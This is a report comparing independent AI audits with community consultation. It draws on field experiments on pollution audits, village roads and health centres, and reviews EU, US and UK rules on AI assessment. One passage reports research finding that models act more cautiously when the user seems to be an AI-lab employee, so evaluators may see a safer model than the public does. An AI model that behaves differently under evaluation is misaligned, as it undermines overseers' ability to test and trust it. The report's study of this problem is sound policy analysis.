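HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion in a press release that presented the company as an industry leader. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue said it had worked with ORCAA to choose a "representative" case. That claim is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's warning.

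At the same time, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces. ORCAA records that HireVue had begun removing the feature before the audit, although headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) could suggest that the audit prompted the change.

The charge of audit-washing is largely fair, because HireVue used a limited audit it had commissioned as evidence of its general good conduct. In its defence, HireVue released ORCAA's findings with their caveats, so critics could compare them with the press release. ORCAA also bears some responsibility, because it wrote a conclusion that a marketing department could quote verbatim.

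### When auditors stop depending on their clients

HireVue chose its own auditor, as employers do under Local Law 144. The best evidence of how much this can distort audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to pay for an annual audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked how accurate these audits were and tested a way to improve them in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

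On paper, Gujarat already had many of the protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. Gujarat's experience suggests that these measures may not be enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

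In the two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they also assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient auditor. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and did not depend on what the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, which is known as back-checking.

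In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

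More accurate audits also led to cleaner factories. Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. Better audits might have done little to reduce pollution if the regulator had not penalized violations.

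The experiment tested the new system as a whole, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### Which of these protections AI auditing has

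AI auditing has few of the features that made Gujarat's audits more honest:

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | AI auditing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the client chooses the auditor | Uncommon, since companies usually choose their own assessors |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | Uncommon for private auditors, though governments fund their own testing institutes |
| A second team repeats some of the measurements | Not routine, though New York's Comptroller reviewed 32 published audits a second time |
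| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Difficult to introduce until auditors agree on what counts as a correct result |

To make auditors more independent, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit them and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would pay a fee to fund it. The design resembles Gujarat's, where auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool. The plants in Gujarat could not opt out, however, and a voluntary scheme may mainly attract the companies with the least to hide.

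Back-checks would be easiest to add for simple measurements. Gerchick and colleagues found hiring audits in which the selection rate did not match the applicant numbers in the same table, an error that anyone repeating the calculation would notice. Chatbot tests are harder to back-check than measurements of chimney smoke, because two honest evaluators may get different results by writing different prompts. A bonus for agreement could therefore encourage evaluators to use the same predictable test.

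### What auditors of the most advanced models can see

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish what they found. That is far more access than the few days of black-box testing outside evaluators have often had.

Even so, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that auditors and academics had doubts about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants access to staff above all, because an auditor can get lost in a million documents. But he fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita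 professor of law, called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture".

Both of Chiodo's points are reasonable, but they are in tension, because the conversations that help an auditor understand a company also lead to friendships with its staff. The Gujarat case suggests a partial remedy. A separate team that never works alongside the staff could repeat a random sample of the resident evaluators' tests.

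Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from published reports. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. Readers could not tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing, so someone outside the company would need to see the full report and settle disputes about what to remove.

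Better access does not solve every problem with the tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that advanced models behave differently on the same task depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI lab. An evaluator who resembles an employee might therefore see a slightly safer model than the public does. Older models sometimes identified the user in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to detect.

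Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of conversations do not reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team, and auditors may struggle to find that many.

Keeping audits up to date is difficult even for hiring software. Local Law 144 requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether the results had changed because the software had changed. If a developer updates an AI model every few months, an annual audit would usually describe a version that people no longer use.

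### What affected people could add to an audit

Even with better pay and access, auditors would tend to miss the most important problem, a system with the wrong purpose, because clients and laws usually don't require them to examine it. For example, Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare a tool's results between groups, but not to consider whether employers should use the tool at all. ORCAA checked whether HireVue's software gave the scores that trained reviewers or standard psychological tests would have given. If the reviewers cannot tell from a video who would do a job well, software that copies them perfectly would still pass that check.

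Audits also miss harms that arise in use when nobody tells the auditor where to look. ORCAA reduced this risk by asking organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, among others, how the software might fail. The people it interviewed raised concerns about accents, head coverings and candidates who could not or would not take the assessment. HireVue then found suggestive evidence in its own records that some groups were more likely to abandon the assessment partway through. An impact ratio based only on completed assessments would leave out the candidates who gave up.

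The audit also led HireVue to examine the roughly 5% of videos that its software set aside for human review. Minority candidates' videos were set aside more often, mainly because these candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the software score short answers, which removed the difference between groups in how often videos went to human review. ORCAA does not report whether this change raised or lowered the candidates' scores. Candidates might well have asked about this, but HireVue chose the remedy, and ORCAA had consulted organisations that represented candidates rather than a sample of candidates.

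Involving candidates even this much may be unusual. *Auditing Work* found no evidence that candidates' outcomes had much influence on New York's audits. One interviewee said their firm cared about candidates but did not think it had to meet their needs as well as the employer's. The wider field was also poorly defined when *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. It warned that, without common standards, outsiders would struggle to verify claims that a system had been audited.

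Affected people could help an audit most before it begins. Job applicants could ask the auditor to include disabled people, count those who abandon the process, and examine the cut-off the employer actually uses. Some might also give an auditor they trust the personal details they withhold from an employer, which would reduce missing data. If the auditor published the applicants' questions before seeing any results, the auditor and the client would also find it harder to choose the measure that made the software look best.

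## Field experiments comparing community monitoring with audits

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial that assigned some AI systems to public consultation and others to independent testing, then compared the harm that followed. Economists have run similar trials on village roads and health centres. Their results apply only partly to AI, because the rock in a road is easier to measure than the harm a chatbot does.

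### Missing money in Indonesian village roads

The closest comparison comes from Indonesia, where *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The money came in three instalments. To get the second and third, the team had to explain its spending at an open village meeting and win the meeting's approval.

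A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project and read out its findings at a village meeting.

In a separate draw, Olken chose about two thirds of the villages for extra public participation. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head usually issues the invitations. The meetings therefore normally drew 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults, mostly from the local elite. Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In about half of these villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation, and the team read out a summary of the replies.

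To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes at random points in every finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's true cost with what the village said it had spent. The team also built four short roads to measure normal losses, such as sand blowing off lorries. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The comparison between audits and participation is fair because neither the auditors nor the villagers supplied this figure.

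The certainty of an audit cut missing spending on roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. Estimates of the reduction range from about five to nine percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether they include smaller works such as culverts. Olken settles on about eight. Villages that auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they also visited earlier, so officials seem to have responded to the threat of an audit rather than to auditors' corrections. Extra participation cut missing spending by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which chance could explain, although the invitations had raised attendance by about 40%.

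Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in audited villages. Auditors found some fault in 90% of those villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, and they rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Relatives of the project's head also became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, possibly because officials had switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. *Efficacy of Top down audits and Community Monitoring*, a survey of later research by Afridi, Dhillon and colleagues, concludes that legal punishment makes audits more effective than punishment by voters does.

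### Why villagers recovered wages but not materials

Participation had a small effect on average. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three quarters of the cost of a road and unskilled labour only about a fifth, so even a 19-point cut in missing wages saved less than 4% of the total.

Olken mainly blames free-riding, which means leaving a task to others because everyone shares the benefit. Officials typically stole wages by persuading villagers to work unpaid as a community service and then charging the project for their labour. A villager who exposed this could hope to receive the money, but one who exposed missing rock would risk a quarrel with the village head for only a longer-lasting road, which the neighbours would enjoy just as much.

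Another possible explanation is that villagers could detect missing wages more easily than missing materials. Olken doubts this, because the suspicions villagers reported in a survey predicted missing wages no better than missing materials. Invitations also reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. But a labourer who hears at a meeting that the project paid for a week of his work knows whether he received the money, while nobody there knows how deep the rock is. Villagers had both more information about stolen wages and more to gain from exposing them, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

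The comment forms worked only when village officials did not control who received them. Where schoolchildren took the forms home, missing spending fell by five to nine percentage points, though some of these estimates are statistically weak. Where neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall. The comments in those villages were more positive even though more money was missing, so the heads had probably favoured people who already liked the project. A developer that chooses whom to consult could likewise get flattering answers without altering any of them.

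### What villagers believed about their roads

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compares the engineers' figures for missing spending with the opinions of 3,691 villagers. About 36% either thought corruption in the road project was possible or refused to answer, which Olken treats as a sign of suspicion. Suspicion was more common where more spending was missing, but only slightly. Where missing spending was 10% higher in relative terms (26.4% of the total instead of 24%, for example), the share of suspicious villagers was 0.8% higher (about 36.3% instead of 36%). The link remained almost as weak after Olken corrected for errors in the engineers' measurements.

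Villagers tended to notice when officials overstated prices, since most people know what sand or gravel costs, but not when officials overstated quantities. On average, the reported prices were about right, and nearly all the missing money was hidden in the quantities. Olken suggests that officials deliberately stole in the way villagers were least able to detect. If so, training villagers to spot one kind of theft might push officials towards another, which is why Olken thinks effective monitoring needs specialists who can detect several kinds.

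Men and better-educated villagers reported more corruption in the same project than their neighbours did. Residents of ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than residents of other villages, but their projects had less money missing, perhaps because people who distrusted one another watched the officials more closely.

Olken would have reached quite different conclusions if he had judged the experiment by villagers' opinions. By that measure, the audits achieved little, and the invitations and comment forms seemed to increase corruption. The forms may have made villagers more aware of existing corruption. A city could make the same mistake if it judged an audit of its housing software by asking residents whether they now trusted the software more.

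### Whether audits discouraged participation

Nearly half the villages that received extra invitations were also certain to be audited. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) examined these villages separately from the rest in *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper with the same main title as Olken's. They combined the villages that received only invitations with those that also received comment forms, and focused on villages where schools had distributed the invitations. The table shows the average share of road spending that was missing.

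| Extra participation | No certain audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |
| Invitations sent through neighbourhood heads | 30.5% | 18.2% |

Invitations sent through schools reduced missing spending by almost as much as an audit did, but adding them to an audit did not reduce it further. This is the best experimental evidence that community monitoring can sometimes replace an audit.

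Gonzalez and colleagues think the audits discouraged participation because villagers saw less point in making an effort if professionals were coming anyway. Records of the meetings partly support this explanation. Invitations led people to raise more problems and made serious responses, such as replacing a supplier, more likely, but only in villages that were not certain to be audited. Attendance rose in both groups, by 13 ordinary villagers per meeting where an audit was not certain and 10.5 where it was, a difference that could be due to chance. Audits and participation may also have deterred the same theft, so that using both prevented little more than using one.

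The evidence for this crowding-out is weak. The difference in how well participation worked with and without an audit is statistically significant in only one of the three main calculations, and there only at the lenient 10% level. Gonzalez and colleagues also divided the villages into smaller groups after Olken had published the results, which sometimes produces striking differences by chance. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether audits and participation are substitutes in general.

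Their claim that participation was almost three times as cost-effective is also doubtful. They estimate a net benefit of $714 per village from participation, compared with $245 from an audit. But they credit participation with all the benefits of an audit and count only the villagers' time as a cost, leaving out the cost of printing and delivering hundreds of invitations. In Olken's experiment, snacks for the extra guests alone cost $5 to $8 a meeting.

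The villagers also had more power than people usually have in a consultation, because they could hold up the next payment by refusing to approve the accounts. The experiment therefore cannot show that a consultation would work as well if its organisers could ignore the participants.

### Two health trials in Uganda

Community monitoring had its most impressive result in rural Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied two rounds of village meetings that local organisations held to help residents hold health centre staff to account. After a year, outpatient visits were 16% higher in the villages with meetings, and the death rate among children under five was 1.7 percentage points lower. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, as summarised by GSDRC, a research service on international development. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* reports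 that the benefits were still present after four years.

That trial covered 50 health centres. About ten years later, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a programme modelled on it. They studied 187 health centres, some of which received the full programme and some none, and followed 7,288 households. Under the programme, residents and staff saw a report card on their health centre, made separate plans for improving it and then agreed on a joint plan. Organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

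After 20 months, patients received better care and were more satisfied, but both improvements were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The programme had no detectable effect on how closely residents monitored the staff, how often they used the health centres or how many children died. The study was large enough to rule out all but small effects on these outcomes. Pressure from residents did not increase, so it does not explain the better care. Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme influenced the staff directly, perhaps because they felt watched or had seen how their centre compared with others.

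Raffler and colleagues attribute the difference between the trials largely to improvements in Ugandan health over the intervening decade. Their programme did reduce deaths in the areas that began with the highest child mortality. Their explanation is plausible, but chance may also have contributed, since a trial of 50 health centres gives less precise estimates than one of 187.

Neither trial compared community monitoring with an outside audit, so neither shows that an audit would have done better. Residents in the later trial also relied on more than their own experience, because researchers had surveyed households and health centres to produce the report cards. In *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, Buntaine and Daniels see a natural division of labour between citizens, who experience poor service directly, and public institutions, which can credibly punish or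 reward officials.

### Community Notes and professional fact-checkers

Social media companies have begun to replace professional checkers with ordinary users. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a system similar to Community Notes on X. Volunteers on X write short corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears publicly only if enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Because the volunteers look for evidence as well as give opinions, Community Notes is closer to a participatory audit than to a consultation.

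*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) searched 664,000 English notes for links to fact-checkers' work and found them in at least 5% of all notes, 7% of those rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. An earlier study had reported only 1.2% overall, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking departments as ordinary news. Links were more common in notes about health, science and scams, and in notes on posts that formed part of a wider conspiracy theory or false story, which is hard to refute in a few lines.

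Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checkers, but their figures support a narrower claim. About 93% of helpful notes contained no link to a fact-checker, and a volunteer can correct many false posts by showing where a photograph came from. The higher share of fact-checking links among helpful notes may also reflect the kinds of post they corrected. But counting links misses volunteers who learned something from a fact-check and then cited another source. Volunteers can probably replace professionals for simple errors. For harder ones they tend to draw on professionals' work, and there may be less of that work if platforms stop paying for it.

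*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between community moderation and professional fact-checking a "false dichotomy". It cites mixed evidence on speed. In one study, groups of 20 to 30 people with varied politics reached accurate verdicts faster than experts, but in another the crowd was faster in fewer than 6% of cases. The paper's support for professionals is not fully independent, because two of its co-authors also worked on the study of links and three others are affiliated with fact-checking organisations.

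They also report that notes on divisive political subjects rarely get enough agreement to appear, even when the facts are clear. The scoring rule for Anthropic's public constitution similarly favoured statements that opposing groups could accept. That is a reasonable way to choose principles, but disagreement about a false claim does not make it harder to disprove.

### What does and does not carry over to AI

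In the terms used for AI systems, missing road money is a departure from stated rules, because the officials said they had spent it on the road and had not. The villages had proposed the roads themselves, so the experiment did not test whether residents are better than auditors at stopping a project with the wrong purpose. It also did not test whether residents are better at recognising harm in context. Affected people have the most to contribute on these two kinds of failure.

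| Finding in other fields | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| People pursue losses they can recover for themselves | Probably. A courier has good reason to query missing pay, but less reason to investigate a small error that affects thousands of people |
| People miss faults they cannot measure | Yes, especially unequal error and hidden or rare behaviour |
| Officials hide theft where residents cannot see it | In part. Many AI faults are accidental, but a developer that fixes only what users complain about will also leave the less visible faults in place |
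| Answers change when an interested party chooses the participants | Yes. Nothing about this problem is peculiar to roads |
| The certainty of an audit improves behaviour | Only if the auditor is independent and a bad result has consequences |
| Audits cut missing spending by about eight points | No. The figure says nothing about the size of any effect on AI systems |
| Audits discourage participation | Unknown. The evidence is weak even for the Indonesian villages |
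| Volunteers use professionals' work for difficult claims | Probably, since many lay auditors of AI also need technical help |

The auditors in Indonesia worked for a government agency, whereas AI companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. A developer may also update a model during an audit, but a finished road stays the same while someone inspects it.

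A government introducing the same software in several hundred local offices could still run a comparable trial. It could randomly assign the offices to consultation, independent testing, both or neither, and give each group the same power to demand changes. A separate team would then measure wrong decisions and other harms in every office. Residents should help choose those measures before the trial begins, because otherwise the team might count only the failures that auditors already know how to find.

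## What laws and frameworks require

None of the main European and American laws and frameworks lets an organisation consult affected communities instead of having its AI system independently checked, or the reverse. Several of them, however, allow an organisation to do neither.

### NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers both independent assessment and community consultation in Measure 1.3. The measure calls for regular assessments by "internal experts" who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". To support these assessments, organisations should consult groups including users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

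A company that only held public meetings would not satisfy Measure 1.3, because there would be no assessment for the meetings to support. A company that used only its own staff might satisfy it, because the wording "and/or" makes outside assessors optional and the company decides how much consultation is necessary. Measure 3.3 adds that affected communities should have a way to report problems and appeal a system's decisions.

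NIST's framework is voluntary, and the agency is updating it, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, says state lawmakers have used the framework as a baseline for binding rules.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets up two separate procedures for "high-risk" systems, which would probably include software that helps a city decide who gets public housing. Under one of them, the city would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the software. The assessment describes how the city will use the software, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, and how staff will supervise it and handle complaints. The city then sends the results to a regulator.

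Article 27, which creates this duty, does not require the city to consult anyone. Only recital 96, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, suggests consultation, saying that organisations could, where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but informing people is one rung below consulting them on Arnstein's ladder.

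The company that supplies the system is responsible for the other procedure, the conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and public benefits, suppliers check their own compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, could mislead readers on this point because it lists these assessments alongside independent audits. An outside body must examine many products that contain AI, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems, mainly those whose supplier has not fully applied official technical standards. The supplier usually chooses that body. The housing software's supplier could therefore declare its own product compliant, and the city could complete its impact assessment without speaking to any tenants.

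Most of these duties were to begin in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which require developers to evaluate them. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

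The Digital Services Act separates consultation from auditing more clearly for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. Recital 90 says they should "test their assumptions with the groups most impacted by the risks", and suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables. Article 37 separately requires an annual independent audit at the company's expense. The audit covers the company's legal duties, including the risk assessment, so an auditor may examine a consultation, but the consultation cannot replace the audit. The company must publish the audit report and information about any consultations it held.

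The rules on auditors' independence are fairly strict. An auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related services in the previous 12 months. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

### Two memos for American government agencies

In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to manage risky uses of AI. Where a system could affect people's rights, for example by influencing who gets housing or benefits, the agency had to consult affected communities and use their feedback in its decisions. If that feedback led the agency to conclude that the system would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use it. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions, and an office that had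 not been directly involved in developing it had to review the results. The consultation and the review were separate requirements, and neither could replace the other.

This was the strongest consultation duty in any of these instruments. However, an office within the same agency could do the review, which would make it an internal audit rather than independent verification.

The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. The new memo still requires testing before use, an impact assessment and review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. It also keeps the consultation requirement, but qualifies it more and replaces affected communities with "end users and the public". A family refused housing assistance is part of the public, but the end users in a benefits program may be the agency's own caseworkers. An agency could survey the caseworkers, invite comments on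 a website and plausibly claim to have complied without seeking out the families. Under both memos, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

### American states and third-party audits

American states have recently paid more attention to auditors than to affected people. Illinois went furthest on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the first state AI law to require independent audits (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

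The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year. The developer selects the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises or restrict the auditor's notes.

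The audit checks whether the developer has met the requirements of one section of the law, including the requirement to follow its own plan. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so one with lenient thresholds could pass by following them. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. This definition would not cover an unfair housing ranking.

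Developers can redact the published audit to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they explain why. Cooley says the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the audit report, but the law only requires the developer to send them the redacted version. Another clause accounts for the possibility that officials hold an unredacted copy.

The section on audits does not require developers or auditors to consult affected people. The public can report serious incidents to the state, but officials "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

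California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The company being assessed may pay these organizations, at market rates and regardless of the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer or user of AI to undergo an audit. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework". That is true only of the system for designating assessors, since Illinois had already made audits compulsory.

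According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have rewarded developers for taking part by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and does not settle the case. This is better for people the system harms, because a narrow audit will not make it harder for them to sue.

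The companion law requires auditors who check compliance with state AI rules to join a public registry by 2029. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore hope for a job with the client as soon as the audit ended, the kind of conflict that Brundage and colleagues wanted waiting periods to prevent. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, but they may struggle to spot it in audits they have not seen.

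Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. Cooley notes that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI require developers to publish their safety plans but not to have anyone audit them.

### The White House accord and federal proposals

No federal law requires private developers to submit to outside assessment. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models 30 days before release. Officials would use that time to look for cybersecurity threats. The developer doesn't pay them, so they are more independent in that respect than a hired auditor, but the public has little way to judge their work. In September a group of AI policy advocates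 called the process confidential and urged the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent committee of the company's board that hears from everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

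The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

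Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and an audit firm might even examine controls it had helped design. The accord is more ambitious than the Illinois law in one respect, though, because the auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work, not only whether the company has complied with a statute.

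Congress could make outside assessment compulsory, but the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse for auditors is only a proposal. Federal action could also weaken existing requirements. A White House policy framework, listed in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws. The framework was still a proposal in July, but if Congress adopted it in that form, Illinois might never hold its first audit.

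### Britain's roadmap

Britain has tried to encourage an auditing industry rather than require audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but says that independent firms make up a relatively small part of it. The department planned to convene experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics for the profession and set up an £11 million innovation fund. It presented assurance largely as a way to increase confidence in AI and so promote its use and economic growth. That rationale gives affected people no particular role. The roadmap was published in September 2025 under Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, so it may no longer reflect British policy.

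### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Consulting affected people | Independent check | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 1.3 | Voluntary | Encouraged, as the organisation thinks necessary | Encouraged, but insiders may do it | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with these duties postponed | Suggested in a recital | Required for some biometric systems and products | Usually the supplier |
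| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Encouraged in a recital | Required every year | The platform |
| US memo, 2024 | Replaced in 2025 | Required where rights were at stake | Internal review required | The agency |
| US memo, 2025 | In force | Qualified duty to hear "end users and the public" | Internal review required | The agency |
| Illinois law | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Not in the section on audits | Required every year | The developer |
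| California laws | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 and a registry by 2029 | State consults civil society groups "as appropriate" | Not required | The client |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not among the four layers | Promised | The company |
| UK roadmap | Previous government's policy | Not required | Not required | The client |

Legal support for consultation has weakened in the United States while support for outside audits has grown. Only one binding duty in the table specifically named affected communities as people to consult, and it lasted about a year. Of the American measures from 2026, California's comes closest to including these communities, because it lists consumer, labour and civil society groups among those the state may consult. Such groups can speak for affected people, but consulting them is not the same as consulting those people directly.

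For the new audits in Illinois and under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. Rules against shared financial interests and success fees help, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. None of the instruments combines the protections that worked in Gujarat.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the public out of some of this testing, because the Illinois law and much of the accord concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These risks mostly involve hidden or rare behaviour that ordinary people would struggle to detect. But someone has to decide which risks to audit, and CDT finds little agreement about what the main risks are. Affected people could contribute more to that decision than to the tests. They know most about systems for housing, hiring and welfare, where the EU mostly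 lets suppliers check their own systems and the new American audit rules mostly do not apply.

The working groups that will help write California's criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not reserve a place for people harmed by AI systems, but the state may invite them.

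## When consultation hides the absence of checking

Few laws require an organisation both to consult people about an AI system and to have it independently tested. When somebody doubts the system, the organisation can therefore often choose which to offer. If it offers a consultation when only a test could resolve the doubt, people may not notice that nobody has run one. Critics call this participation-washing, but they also use the term for consultations that were rushed, unpaid or ignored, which are different problems that an independent test would not fix.

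### A test for participation-washing

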